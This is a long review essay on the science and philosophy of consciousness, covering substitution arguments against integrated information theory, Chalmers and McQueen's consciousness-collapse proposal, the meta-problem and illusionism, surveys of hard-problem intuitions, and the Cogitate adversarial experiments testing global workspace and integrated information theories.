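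Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies with a proof that no substitutes exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Hoel has since extended the argument to such theories in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025). He imagines replacing a program with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a theory's prediction changes, the theory is false. If the prediction could never change, the details of the original program did not matter, and Hoel considers the theory trivial. Functionalist theories might therefore avoid substitution only if their predictions are guaranteed in advance to match whatever the reports suggest.

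The unfolding and substitution arguments both assume that reports are as good a guide to experience in the substitute as they are in a person. This assumption is itself a pre-experimental bridging principle, and a defender of IIT can reject it. People trust one another's reports partly because they are alike in other ways, and a machine designed to give the same reports might not be like them in those ways. Researchers could then test IIT on ordinary human brains, where they already rely on reports, and success there would give some support to its claims about other systems. But if a rival theory made the same predictions about ordinary brains and different ones about unfolded networks, reports could not show which theory was right. The same problem arises for any psychophysical law that applies beyond the systems whose reports researchers have reason to trust.

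### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The Cogitate Consortium had recently presented an experiment on the theory, and according to The New York Times (2025), the critics said the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* quotes the letter's main complaint. The signatories objected that, on some interpretations, the theory implies that even plants may be conscious. They thought it should be labeled pseudoscience until scientists could test the theory as a whole, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that it shares with many other theories. They added that they did not deny that it had intellectual merit.

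The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. The signatories, writing as IIT-Concerned, explained their objections at greater length in a comment, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025). The group included Dennett, Frankish and Doerig. Tononi and colleagues replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge of pseudoscience and tried to draw positive lessons for the field. Seth had already written in Nautilus that nearly half the respondents to a survey at the field's main conference considered the theory definitely or probably promising.

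The complaint about plants is not a good reason to call the theory unscientific, because a theory can have consequences that are hard to believe and still be testable. Barrett and colleagues, who include Seth, do not think this consequence is a problem. The complaint about testing is stronger. Nobody has computed Φ for a brain, so the existing evidence supports only weaker claims, such as the claim that the brain's response to magnetic stimulation is more complex when people are conscious. Other theories can arguably accommodate that result. Barrett and colleagues therefore distinguish strong IIT, the claim that every experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, from weak IIT, the search for measures that help to explain consciousness in particular experiments. Success for weak IIT is little evidence that the strong claim is true. But if Kleiner and Hoel are right, no theory whose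 claims go beyond the reports could pass a test of all its claims, so the standard in the letter would exclude much more than IIT.

### Could consciousness collapse quantum states?

If IIT states a law leading from physical systems to experience, it does not explain how nonphysical experience could affect a causally closed physical world. Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen explored adding a law in the other direction, according to which consciousness makes quantum states collapse.

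In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of several positions. The Schrödinger equation describes how superpositions develop, but it does not turn them into single positions. Yet anyone who measures the particle finds it in one place. Textbooks usually say that measurement collapses the superposition, without defining measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the collapse. If a friend in a sealed laboratory observed the particle and obeyed the Schrödinger equation, the friend would be in a superposition of seeing different results, which Wigner thought absurd.

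The philosopher David Albert objected that "conscious" is too imprecise a word for a law of physics. Chalmers and McQueen reply that a mathematical theory could make it precise. They use IIT as an example without endorsing it, and say they have considerable sympathy with other interpretations of quantum mechanics, especially many-worlds, in which there is no collapse.

In the simplest version of their proposal, consciousness can never be in a superposition. They show that the quantum Zeno effect rules this out. A quantum system moves from one definite state to another by passing through superpositions of the two, and frequent measurement keeps returning it to where it started. The chance that it has moved grows, at first, with the square of the time since the last collapse. Suppose this chance is 1 in 100 after a second. After a tenth of a second it is 1 in 10,000, so ten measurements in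 a second give a total chance of about 1 in 1,000. A hundred measurements reduce it to about 1 in 10,000. If consciousness could never be in a superposition, collapse would be continuous and the chance would be zero. Nobody could wake up from a nap, and a universe that began without consciousness would never have acquired any.

To avoid this, Chalmers and McQueen allow superpositions of consciousness but make them unstable. They borrow a model from the physicist Philip Pearle, who compared collapse to gambling. Two players start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one has everything. The player who starts with $60 wins 60 per cent of the time. In the same way, the weights of the states in a superposition fluctuate until only one state remains, and each state's chance of being that one is its initial weight. In this model, superpositions of very different experiences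 can collapse quickly, while superpositions of slightly different ones can last long enough to avoid the Zeno effect. But the model requires superposed states of consciousness, which Wigner thought absurd. Chalmers and McQueen consider this a significant drawback, and admit that it is far from clear what such a state would be like.

Chalmers and McQueen also had to decide which property resists superposition. In a related model, set out in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018), Elias Okon and Miguel Ángel Sebastián chose Φ. Chalmers and McQueen object that someone looking at a screen might be in a superposition of seeing green and seeing blue. If both experiences had the same Φ, nothing would make the person see only one colour. Okon and Sebastián think interactions with the environment make an exact match extremely unlikely. Instead of Φ, Chalmers and McQueen use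 the whole structure that the 2014 version of IIT assigns to an experience, so the speed of collapse depends on how different the experiences are.

### What an experiment could show

Because even two units can have a Φ above zero, a quantum computer might test the idea. Researchers would put a swapping pair of units into a superposition of states with different structures and look for interference, the pattern that shows a superposition persists. If the interference lasted, either IIT would be wrong about such simple systems or consciousness would not cause rapid collapse. If it disappeared faster than ordinary quantum mechanics predicts, that would support the proposal. A 2016 experiment came close to this test by putting a device in a superposition of swapping two bits and leaving them alone. But the bits did not feed back to each other, so they probably had no integrated information.

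Chalmers and McQueen think it would be foolhardy to bet against researchers finding superpositions in larger and larger systems. Interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms already counts against the idea that very simple physical properties cause rapid collapse. A supporter could respond to further such results by setting a higher threshold for consciousness, making collapse slower, or replacing IIT with another theory. An experiment would therefore test a particular combination of assumptions, not the general idea that consciousness causes collapse.

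McQueen and two physicists, Ian Durham and Markus Müller, have since found that the predictions are more complicated than they first seemed. In the simplest collapse equation, each state i has a number aᵢ, and a superposition of states i and k decays at a rate proportional to

(aᵢ − aₖ)²

On the older version of IIT, the pair's four states are related like the corners of a square, with each differing moderately from two of the others and more from the one opposite. The numbers aᵢ are positions on a line, and four points on a line cannot have the same distances between them as the corners of a square, so some superpositions would have to collapse faster than the difference between the experiences warrants. A general solution needs many such numbers for each state, and up to 27 collapse terms for two units with two states each. Three units with three states each need 385 terms.

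Switching to the current version of IIT does not help. In that version, the pair's four states count as a single experience, so a superposition of them would no longer be a test. Larger systems have far too many relations. One five-unit example has more than 13,000, and McQueen and colleagues argue that each independent relation would need its own term. This makes it hard to calculate how fast a system complex enough to be worth testing should collapse, and therefore hard to distinguish that collapse from ordinary disturbance by the environment.

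The most direct experiment, which Chalmers and McQueen call far-fetched, would be to isolate a person, put them in a superposition of two conscious states, and look for interference. Finding it would count against the view that human consciousness collapses quantum states. Failing to find it would suggest that something about people causes collapse, but no measurement could show whether the cause is experience or the physical structure that always accompanies it. Chalmers and McQueen favor experience, partly because a basic law should concern a basic property and partly because people already believe that their experiences affect what they do. If they are right, the usual quantum probabilities would still apply, so consciousness could help settle which of several possible actions a person takes, but it would not make the person any more likely to behave intelligently or to say "I am conscious".

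## Why people think there is a hard problem: psychological explanations from 2016

When someone says that consciousness is puzzling, the statement has causes in the brain. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers called the task of explaining why people say and think such things the "meta-problem". Producing a statement is a function, so this is an easy problem by his own classification. He also requires that the explanation not mention experience, which rules out saying that people find consciousness puzzling because they have noticed that it is.

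Chalmers wants to explain several related convictions, which he calls "problem intuitions", including that no account of the brain would explain experience, that experience is not physical, that Mary learns something when she first sees red, and that zombies are conceivable. Materialists had long tried to explain such convictions away, as Place did with his phenomenological fallacy. Chalmers proposed his own explanation in 1990 and later used it to support the idea that information has an experiential aspect. Interest grew after 2016, when Keith Frankish introduced the name "illusionism" for the view that experience in Chalmers's sense only seems to exist. Illusionists need to explain why it seems to. Chalmers is not an illusionist, but he says he would be one if he were a materialist.

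### How a brain might come to be puzzled

Suppose a robot reports a green object in front of it. If someone asks why it says so, it can answer that it is representing a green object. If they then ask how it knows that, it can't say, because its designers gave it no access to the mechanism. It would treat being in that state as something it knows directly, as people treat their experiences.

Direct knowledge of our own minds doesn't fully explain why consciousness seems mysterious, because people know their own beliefs directly too. A woman who believes that Canberra is in Australia needs no evidence that she believes it, yet hardly anyone finds her belief as mysterious as pain. Chalmers checks whether each proposed mechanism can explain this difference, and most have trouble doing so.

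The philosopher Derk Pereboom and others have a more promising idea, which compares introspection to colour vision. The visual system has no information about the physics of a coloured surface, so it labels surfaces that affect it in the same way as sharing a quality. Because it represents these qualities separately from size and position, they seem simple and unlike anything physical. Introspection may work in the same way. It has to track which brain states are alike but has no access to neurons, so it labels the states with simple qualities that nothing in the brain needs to have. It can represent a belief by what the belief is about, so it needs no special quality for it. But many philosophers deny that experiences even seem to have qualities of their own. They think someone looking at grass seems to be aware of the greenness of the grass, not of a green quality in the mind.

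The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory is about this awareness. Attention is a complicated process in which the brain handles some signals more thoroughly than others. Graziano proposes that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of this process, much as it uses a rough model of the body to control movement. The model leaves out the neurons and represents only that the person is aware of, say, an apple. When people talk about their awareness, they are reporting what is in the model.

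Chalmers thinks something like this is probably part of the answer, but he thinks Graziano says too little about why the model should make awareness seem non-physical. Leaving out the physical details is not enough to do that. When someone in a crowd blocks our view of another person's head, we don't normally see the other person as headless. Most people don't know how their computers work, but they don't conclude that the processes inside are non-physical. Chalmers also doubts that the brain is modelling attention, because people seem to be aware of things they aren't attending to. He would say the model simplifies perception, or mental representation in general.

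Closer To Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness* quotes several other proposals, including one by Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson. They describe the brain as making inferences at many levels, and argue that it may treat some mid-level inferences as especially certain. For example, a person looking at a stick half under water may doubt that the stick is bent but not that it looks bent. People who notice that things may not be as they look may come to think of appearances as something special, and then wonder what appearances could be.

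Nobody has yet turned these ideas into a full explanation. Chalmers combined seven of them, and said that the result was in some respects closer to a description of what needs explaining. The mechanisms do not yet explain people's sense of being directly acquainted with their experiences, a sense that may be what sets experiences apart from beliefs. The analogy with colour also doesn't explain why most people can accept that tomatoes lack the simple red quality they seem to have, while very few can accept that they themselves have no experiences. If the brain produces both appearances in the same way, people should find them about equally easy to give up. The philosopher François Kammerer has emphasised a more general form of this problem.

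Researchers could test such mechanisms by building them. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris used theorem-proving software to write a small program that produced statements with some of the structure of human remarks about experience. Few people would call the program conscious, so its output suggests that a simple mechanism can produce some talk of this kind without any experience, though the program is far from reproducing everything people say.

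### Illusionism and the debunking argument

Weak illusionists say that experience exists but lacks some feature it seems to have. Chalmers accepts a little of this, since he thinks people wrongly suppose that they see the whole visual field in detail. Strong illusionists say that there is no experience in his sense. He and Frankish agree that only the strong view would dissolve the hard problem. A weak illusionist who says that pain only seems non-physical still has to explain why it feels like anything.

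Frankish (2024) describes illusionism as denying "phenomenal" properties, which philosophers have traditionally thought make experience conscious. He notes that some critics take this as a denial of consciousness itself, or of whatever gives it ethical value. The view is close to Dennett's, but it relies less on asking what would be left without the functions and more on a future psychological explanation of why people think something would be left.

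Illusionists can use such an explanation in what philosophers call a debunking argument. Chalmers sets it out roughly as follows:

1. There is a correct explanation of why people believe they are conscious, and it is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. Therefore, people's beliefs that they are conscious are not justified.

Philosophers have argued in the same way about God. If people would believe in God for psychological reasons whether or not God existed, they would be right only by luck. On this argument, believing in God or consciousness gives no reason to think that either exists, though both still could.

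Two of Chalmers's three replies rely on the close relation between people and their experiences, which he had also used to defend epiphenomenalism. If a belief about one's own pain partly consists of the pain, an explanation that leaves out the pain does not explain the whole belief. And if direct acquaintance with the pain justifies the belief, the belief is justified whatever causes it. An illusionist will accept neither reply, because both assume that there are experiences.

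His other, better reply concerns the word "independent". A physicist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing particles and light, without ever mentioning a table. This doesn't make the belief unjustified, because the particles make up the table and the table causes the belief. Similarly, an explanation of people's statements about experience might leave out experience even though experience causes those statements. Chalmers calls this view realizationism. It fits best with Russellian monism or interactionism, though some materialists could also accept it. Epiphenomenalists cannot use this reply, because they hold that experience plays no part in causing the beliefs.

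Chalmers admits that some discomfort remains and turns it into a second argument. If the structure of the brain's processing is enough to explain what people say about experience, any truth in what they say looks like a coincidence. Psychophysical laws could connect the processing to experience, but then, as with Carroll's argument, it seems lucky that the laws are as they are. Under other laws, people might have felt pleasure while complaining of pain. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests that experiences are by their nature powers to bring about certain effects. Her view avoids the coincidence if nothing else could have those powers, but it rules out some of the zombies that Chalmers uses to argue against materialism.

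Thirty-nine philosophers and scientists commented on Chalmers's paper. Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, questioned Chalmers's formulation of the problem of luck, proposed another, and considered illusionism as one response. Chalmers replied to the commentaries in three papers, including *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020).

Chalmers argues that strong illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and if it were true nobody would. Illusionists answer that their theory predicts he will find this obvious. He agrees, but says that his evidence is the pain, not the fact that he finds it obvious. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that people who use this argument cannot show that its main premise has the kind of support it needs. Frankish, in a passage quoted by Closer To Truth, asks what could justify continued confidence in consciousness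 once psychologists had explained away every intuition about it. He thinks any answer would require extravagant metaphysics. Chalmers appeals to acquaintance, the same direct knowledge of experience he claimed against Dennett in the 1990s, so the meta-problem has not brought the two sides closer on this point.

David Papineau, a materialist who believes in pain, objects from a different position. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, welcomes the attempt to explain the intuitions. He complains that Chalmers then rejects type-B materialism by returning to the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts, and so misses how naturally that view handles the problem. Chalmers does dismiss it quickly, mostly by referring to his earlier arguments. A type-B materialist can explain psychologically why people resist identifying conscious states with physical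 states and still believe in pain, which is easier to accept than strong illusionism. But explaining the resistance would only remove an objection to the identity, not provide a reason to accept it.

### How many people have the intuition?

Chalmers once cited informal surveys to show that most people share his assumption that there is more to experience than functions. Psychologists and philosophers have since begun to ask people about the hard problem more systematically, but in 2018 Chalmers knew of little research on the central intuitions.

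*Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* (Díaz 2021) reports four online studies of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 58 participants read that every pain goes with activity in one region of the brain, and that the position of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a similar passage about water and H2O. They then rated, on a six-point scale, the statements that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and that the feeling of pain "is just" that activity. Of the participants, 81 per cent agreed with the first statement and 79 per cent with the second. The average ratings did not differ significantly from those for water.

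Díaz wondered whether the science in the passage had pushed people towards agreement. In a second study, some of the 64 participants read a shorter passage or none. This made no significant difference, and 81 and 77 per cent agreed with the two statements. People were somewhat readier to accept the statements about water. For the third study, Díaz rewrote the passage to call pain subjective and brain activity objective, and to say that the relation between them was controversial. Agreement among the 60 participants fell to 47 per cent for the explanation and 57 per cent for the identity. Of the 26 who rejected the identity, 15 gave reasons such as that pain is more than neural activity, and 15 said that the science was incomplete or poor, with four giving both kinds of reason. The people who sorted these answers often disagreed, so the split is rough.

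The fourth study, with 119 people, added two statements opposite to the earlier ones, that pain is different from the brain activity and that the activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain. Across all four statements, 41 per cent of participants leaned towards a gap, 48 per cent leaned against one, and 11 per cent were exactly in the middle. People who thought well of the science were less likely to see a gap. Díaz concludes that the intuition is not widespread, that it comes from doubts about the science when it occurs, and that this suggests there is no hard problem.

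The last two conclusions are too strong. People may have thought poorly of the science because they already rejected what it seemed to imply. Díaz tried to rule this out by measuring how much people attend to their inner lives, but the measure used statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which someone could accept without ever having thought about what pain is like. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.24 that brain activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 4.33 that it cannot explain what pain is like. Individuals who agreed with one statement tended to disagree with the other, but both averages were slightly above the midpoint.

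Other studies are just as hard to interpret. Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo found in 2018 that the more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the harder people thought it was for science to explain. But for most of the phenomena, the average participant still expected a full scientific explanation one day. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and other people about a robot. Most philosophers denied that it could see red or feel pain, while other people tended to say it could see red but not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery took this as evidence that ordinary people, unlike philosophers, do not group seeing and feeling together as experiences. Chalmers replied that "see" can simply mean "detect". In *No Problem* (2019), Sytsma and Ozdemir extended the study across cultures and again concluded that the philosophers' concept of experience is not widespread.

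In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020), Chalmers claimed that most people tend to have problem intuitions, at least among "reflective people in contemporary Western cultures". Díaz's fourth study tested reflection with trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. People who did well were no more likely to see a gap. This is some evidence against Chalmers's claim, although four trick questions may not measure the kind of reflection he had in mind.

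Professional philosophers see a problem more often. In the PhilPapers survey that David Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, 56 per cent favoured physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent favoured non-physicalism. On zombies, 36 per cent thought them conceivable but not possible, 23 per cent thought them possible and 16 per cent thought them inconceivable. (Chalmers's 2018 paper misprints the second answer as "impossible".) In the 2020 survey, about 62 per cent of those who answered said there is a hard problem or leaned that way, and about 30 per cent said or leaned towards no. Many philosophers therefore seem to see a hard problem without becoming dualists. A poll cannot show whether their training helped them notice the problem or taught them to see one.

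These figures weaken Chalmers's use of informal polls to put the burden of proof on Dennett, since an audience that has just heard a lecture on consciousness is a poor sample. But they don't shift the burden to Chalmers. Someone who agrees that pain is just brain activity may be a type-B materialist who believes in pain as firmly as Chalmers does, and Díaz did not ask whether anyone doubted that they feel pain. The figures are more relevant to the proposed mechanisms. All human brains would share most of these mechanisms, so if many people never feel the puzzle, something else, such as education or culture, must explain the difference. Irvine, another commentator, thinks we should take the possibility that some people lack these intuitions altogether as seriously as the assumption that everyone has them.

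In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?*, published in *Scientific American*, Bayne (2026) raised the possibility that our understanding of consciousness is fundamentally wrong. If it is, asking people whether consciousness is physical may be like asking medieval physicists about natural places. The term "hard problem" has also become less precise as it has spread. Shermer (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness Is an Insoluble One*, introduces it by saying that only a dolphin can fully know what it is like to be a dolphin. That is closer to Nagel's point about bats than to Chalmers's question of why dolphins, or people, have any experience at all. Two people who both say there is a hard problem may therefore mean different things by it.

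### Would a solution make bridge principles unnecessary?

If psychologists found a mechanism that explained everything people say about experience, a strong illusionist would have nothing left to explain and no use for laws connecting the brain with experience. A type-B materialist would still need an identity between experience and something physical, and Chalmers would still need a law, because both think that pain exists as well as talk about pain. Solving the meta-problem would therefore make bridge principles unnecessary only for someone who also denies that experience exists. Explaining what people say does not show that experience doesn't exist, since realists can accept the same explanation.

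Klein and Barron are more optimistic. They adopt an account on which scientists explain something by finding out which interventions change it, and argue that the interventions that resolve the hard problem should also resolve the meta-problem. For example, if stimulating one brain area changed both how a pain felt and what the patient said about it, the same experiment would help to explain both. But Chalmers hopes to infer his laws from this sort of evidence, which links interventions to the experiences they change. Researchers would also have to rely on the patient's report to show that the feeling had changed.

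For those who believe in experience, explaining why people think there is a hard problem would be most useful for choosing between bridge principles. Chalmers argues that whatever physical process underlies consciousness should also help to explain why people judge that they are conscious, since it would be very strange if the two were largely unrelated. Integrated information theory (IIT) has difficulty here because, as in the unfolding argument, a system with no integrated information could give all the same reports. Global workspace theory does a little better, because people can report only what is globally available, but this does not explain why they find consciousness puzzling. Chalmers himself had suggested that any state carrying information might seem like a simple quality when we introspect, but beliefs carry information and do not seem that way, so he now thinks his proposal may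 need further conditions.

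## Experiments that set theories against each other, 2018 to 2026

Neuroscientists have also tried to choose between global workspace theory and integrated information theory (IIT) by asking supporters of each to predict the results of the same experiment. They announced the first results in New York in June 2023, on the night that Christof Koch settled a bet he had lost to Chalmers.

### The bet

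In June 1998, in a bar in Bremen, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find the neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. By 2018 neither man could remember the exact terms, but the journalist Per Snaprud had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet and still had the cassette. On the tape, according to New Scientist (2018), Chalmers says the signature would be "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties", and he thinks they agreed on fewer than ten. An intrinsic property might be a neuron's pattern of firing, or the genes that regulate its chemical signals. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* describes the bet more loosely, as being about a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness.

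On either version, Koch only had to find a neural correlate of consciousness, not explain why anyone has experiences. Chalmers wanted researchers to look for correlates, so he could have lost the bet without retracting anything he had said about the hard problem. When Snaprud asked whether success would solve the mystery, Chalmers answered that finding a correlate is different from finding an explanation. He thought a fundamental theory would take another 100 or 200 years.

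By then Koch supported IIT and no longer relied on a special type of neuron. He told Chalmers that the best candidate was a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, where the relevant intrinsic property would be how the neurons are connected. Chalmers objected that phi belongs to a network and not to particular neurons. Koch agreed that particular neurons were unlikely to contain a "magical" property, so the idea behind the original bet had lost its main supporter five years before the deadline.

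More than 800 people attended the 2023 event (Zimmer 2023). *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) reports that Koch conceded on stage that nobody had yet firmly identified the neural correlates of consciousness, and called the outcome "a victory for science". He gave Chalmers a bottle of Madeira. The two men seem to have made a new 25-year bet, since Murphy's *Consciousness* quotes the science writer John Horgan as hoping to see Koch hand over another case of wine in 2048.

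### What the two theories predicted

The results presented that night came from an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what each result would mean. The Cogitate Consortium traces its collaboration to a meeting in Seattle in March 2018. Giulio Tononi represented IIT, and Stanislas Dehaene represented the global neuronal workspace theory, which restates Baars's account of the mind's organisation as claims about particular brain areas. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The full results appeared in *Nature* in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

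Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so the predictions were about where in the brain each theory's supporters expected to find the correlate of consciousness. Dehaene considered the prefrontal cortex the most important area, which he thinks "ignites" with a burst of activity when information enters the workspace. Tononi chose the hot zone, because its dense, grid-like connections should favour integration.

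| Question | Workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about a picture? | The prefrontal cortex carries it | The back of the cortex carries it best, and adding prefrontal recordings does not help |
| When are these areas active? | In a burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | For as long as the picture is visible |
| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The specialised areas and early visual cortex, throughout |

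The neuroscientist Anil Seth regrets in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) that these predictions do not test either theory's core claims, but he thinks the theories could not have been compared otherwise. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist whose prediction failed could give up the claim about the brain area and keep the theory.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up symbols resembling letters. Each picture appeared clearly in the centre of the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, facing left, right or forwards, though its direction was never relevant to the task. In each block of trials, participants looked out for two targets. In some blocks these were a particular face and object, which made letters and symbols irrelevant, and in others they were a letter and a symbol, which made faces and objects irrelevant. This let the researchers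 look for brain activity that goes with seeing a picture whether or not it is relevant to the person's task.

Of the participants, 120 had fMRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. They developed their fMRI and MEG analyses on a third of those participants and tested the predictions on the rest.

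### What the recordings showed

To find out where the brain carries information about a picture, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from the recordings whether someone was seeing a face or an object. They trained it on trials where these pictures were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials where they were relevant. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With recordings from the back of the brain, the program was right more than 95 per cent of the time, for about as long as the picture lasted. With prefrontal recordings, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Adding the prefrontal recordings to those from the back of the brain did not improve its accuracy. IIT predicted that result, but it is also compatible with the workspace theory, since a workspace broadcasts information without adding any.

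The program could also identify which of three ways a face was turned. Its accuracy was about 95 per cent with the electrodes at the back, but no better than chance (33 per cent) with the prefrontal electrodes. With MEG, accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35 per cent, but the signal may have leaked from further back. The registered criterion required decoding both category and orientation, so the workspace theory at best barely met it. The prefrontal electrodes also carried no information about which particular face or object someone was looking at.

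The workspace theory failed most clearly on timing. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the pair of bursts the theory predicted. The analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. IIT passed its own timing test because 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. But that test was lenient. Only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes did this, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

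Neither theory succeeded on the registered measure of synchrony. The specialised areas synchronised with early visual cortex, but for at most the first 0.75 seconds and at lower frequencies than IIT had predicted. The electrodes showed no synchrony between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex in the predicted period, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared. The researchers then tried a measure of whether two signals grow stronger and weaker together. It showed a brief connection with the prefrontal cortex at about the right time, but this is weaker evidence because they chose the measure after the first had failed.

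These results bear mainly on where the correlate of consciousness is, and less on which functional property goes with consciousness. Information might be globally available without a second burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, and a network might be highly integrated without synchrony in the frequency range the researchers examined.

### How each side responded

Tononi's side concluded that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness, without the prefrontal cortex or global broadcasting. This goes beyond the evidence, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex. The results show that the back of the brain carries more information about a picture, but not what someone would experience if it worked alone. On synchrony, Tononi's side pointed out, fairly, that only 12 electrodes were in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. It also suggested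 that the relevant synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, which is a new hypothesis that needs new data.

Dehaene emphasised that the prefrontal cortex responded to faces and objects that were irrelevant to the task, as his theory had predicted. He argued that the codes for finer details are spread over millions of intermingled prefrontal neurons, and that large electrodes, which pool the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, would miss them. In a lecture, Dehaene (2026) again supported this argument with recordings from single neurons in monkeys, including those from Kapoor's no-report experiment.

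Dehaene's more interesting reply questions the experiment's assumption that people experience a clearly visible picture for as long as it is on the screen. A surprise memory test had confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant pictures, but Dehaene suggested that they noticed each one briefly and then thought about something else. This is easy to believe, since patients saw 720 pictures and the MEG participants saw 1,440. If he is right, the prefrontal cortex should show a short burst of activity, and the lasting activity at the back of the brain is unconscious processing. He noted that visual neurons also respond selectively under general anaesthesia.

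The assumption Dehaene rejects is another pre-experimental bridging principle, so the recordings could not test it. But he had agreed to the prediction about the second burst beforehand, and his reply makes it hard to count a missing burst against the theory without knowing how long the experience lasts. He wants a new experiment in which participants estimate the duration themselves. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's impasse to a related assumption, that waking life is a stream of conscious representations.

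### Contests still under way

The next contest between the same theories uses monkeys and mice. Its plan, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), contains a revised version of the workspace theory. The theory no longer directly predicts a second burst of activity when the picture disappears, because the animal may not notice that it has gone. The workspace now keeps information active for as long as the animal is conscious of it, whereas in the earlier contest it was supposed to store the information silently between bursts. These corrections may be reasonable, but they mean that the prediction that failed will count for little in the new experiment.

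Unlike the human study, the experiments by Gibbons and colleagues will disrupt the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in monkeys and light-controlled silencing of neurons in mice. The researchers will then see whether they can still tell from the rest of the cortex what the animal is looking at or listening to. The workspace theory predicts that the disruption will change how accurately they can do this from the parietal cortex in monkeys, and make them less accurate in mice. IIT predicts that they will still do better than chance from the parietal and sensory areas. Both predictions would be correct if, for example, accuracy fell from 90 to 70 per cent, with chance at 50. Even if the information survived intact, researchers would need a further reason to think that the animal was still conscious of the stimulus.

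The Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded five of these contests. As of 2025, only the Cogitate Consortium had published results from one, according to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*. According to the same article, such contests are unlikely to eliminate theories because more than two dozen exist, each contest takes years and tests only a few, and supporters can revise a theory after it fails.

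One of the others, INTREPID, compares IIT with two theories on which perception depends on the brain's predictions about its sensory input. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from the project, compares the three. One of the predictive theories, active inference, holds that the contents of people's consciousness change only when they actively sample the world, by moving their eyes or shifting their attention.

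*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test using motion-induced blindness, an illusion in which a stationary spot disappears from view while a pattern moves around it. When participants report that the spot has vanished, on some trials they look at the place where it was, and on others they keep their eyes still while the display moves to produce the same image on the retina. They press a button when they see the spot again. Active inference predicts that the spot will reappear sooner when they move their eyes, and finding no difference would be strong evidence against the theory. Finding a difference would be less informative, because the rival theories predict, with little confidence, either no effect or an effect in the same direction. The team was still collecting data when it published this plan.

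Another INTREPID experiment tests a more distinctive claim of IIT, that a silent neuron can contribute to experience because the system's causal structure depends partly on what the neuron could have done. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of whether differences in connections distort the space people experience even where there is no neural activity. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) lists finding out whether inactive neurons contribute to consciousness among the project's main aims. Most theories connect experience with what neurons are doing, so a positive result would give researchers evidence about which property goes with consciousness.

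Higher-order theories hold that a perception becomes conscious only when another brain state represents it. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS Empirical Tests of Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness Is Accelerating Research* describes a contest between several versions, which began in 2024 under the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming. The Cogitate results already create difficulties for versions in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, but not for those in which it only makes content elsewhere in the brain conscious. Recurrent processing theory and IIT both predict that the content is at the back of the cortex, so the success of that prediction does not favour either theory over the other.

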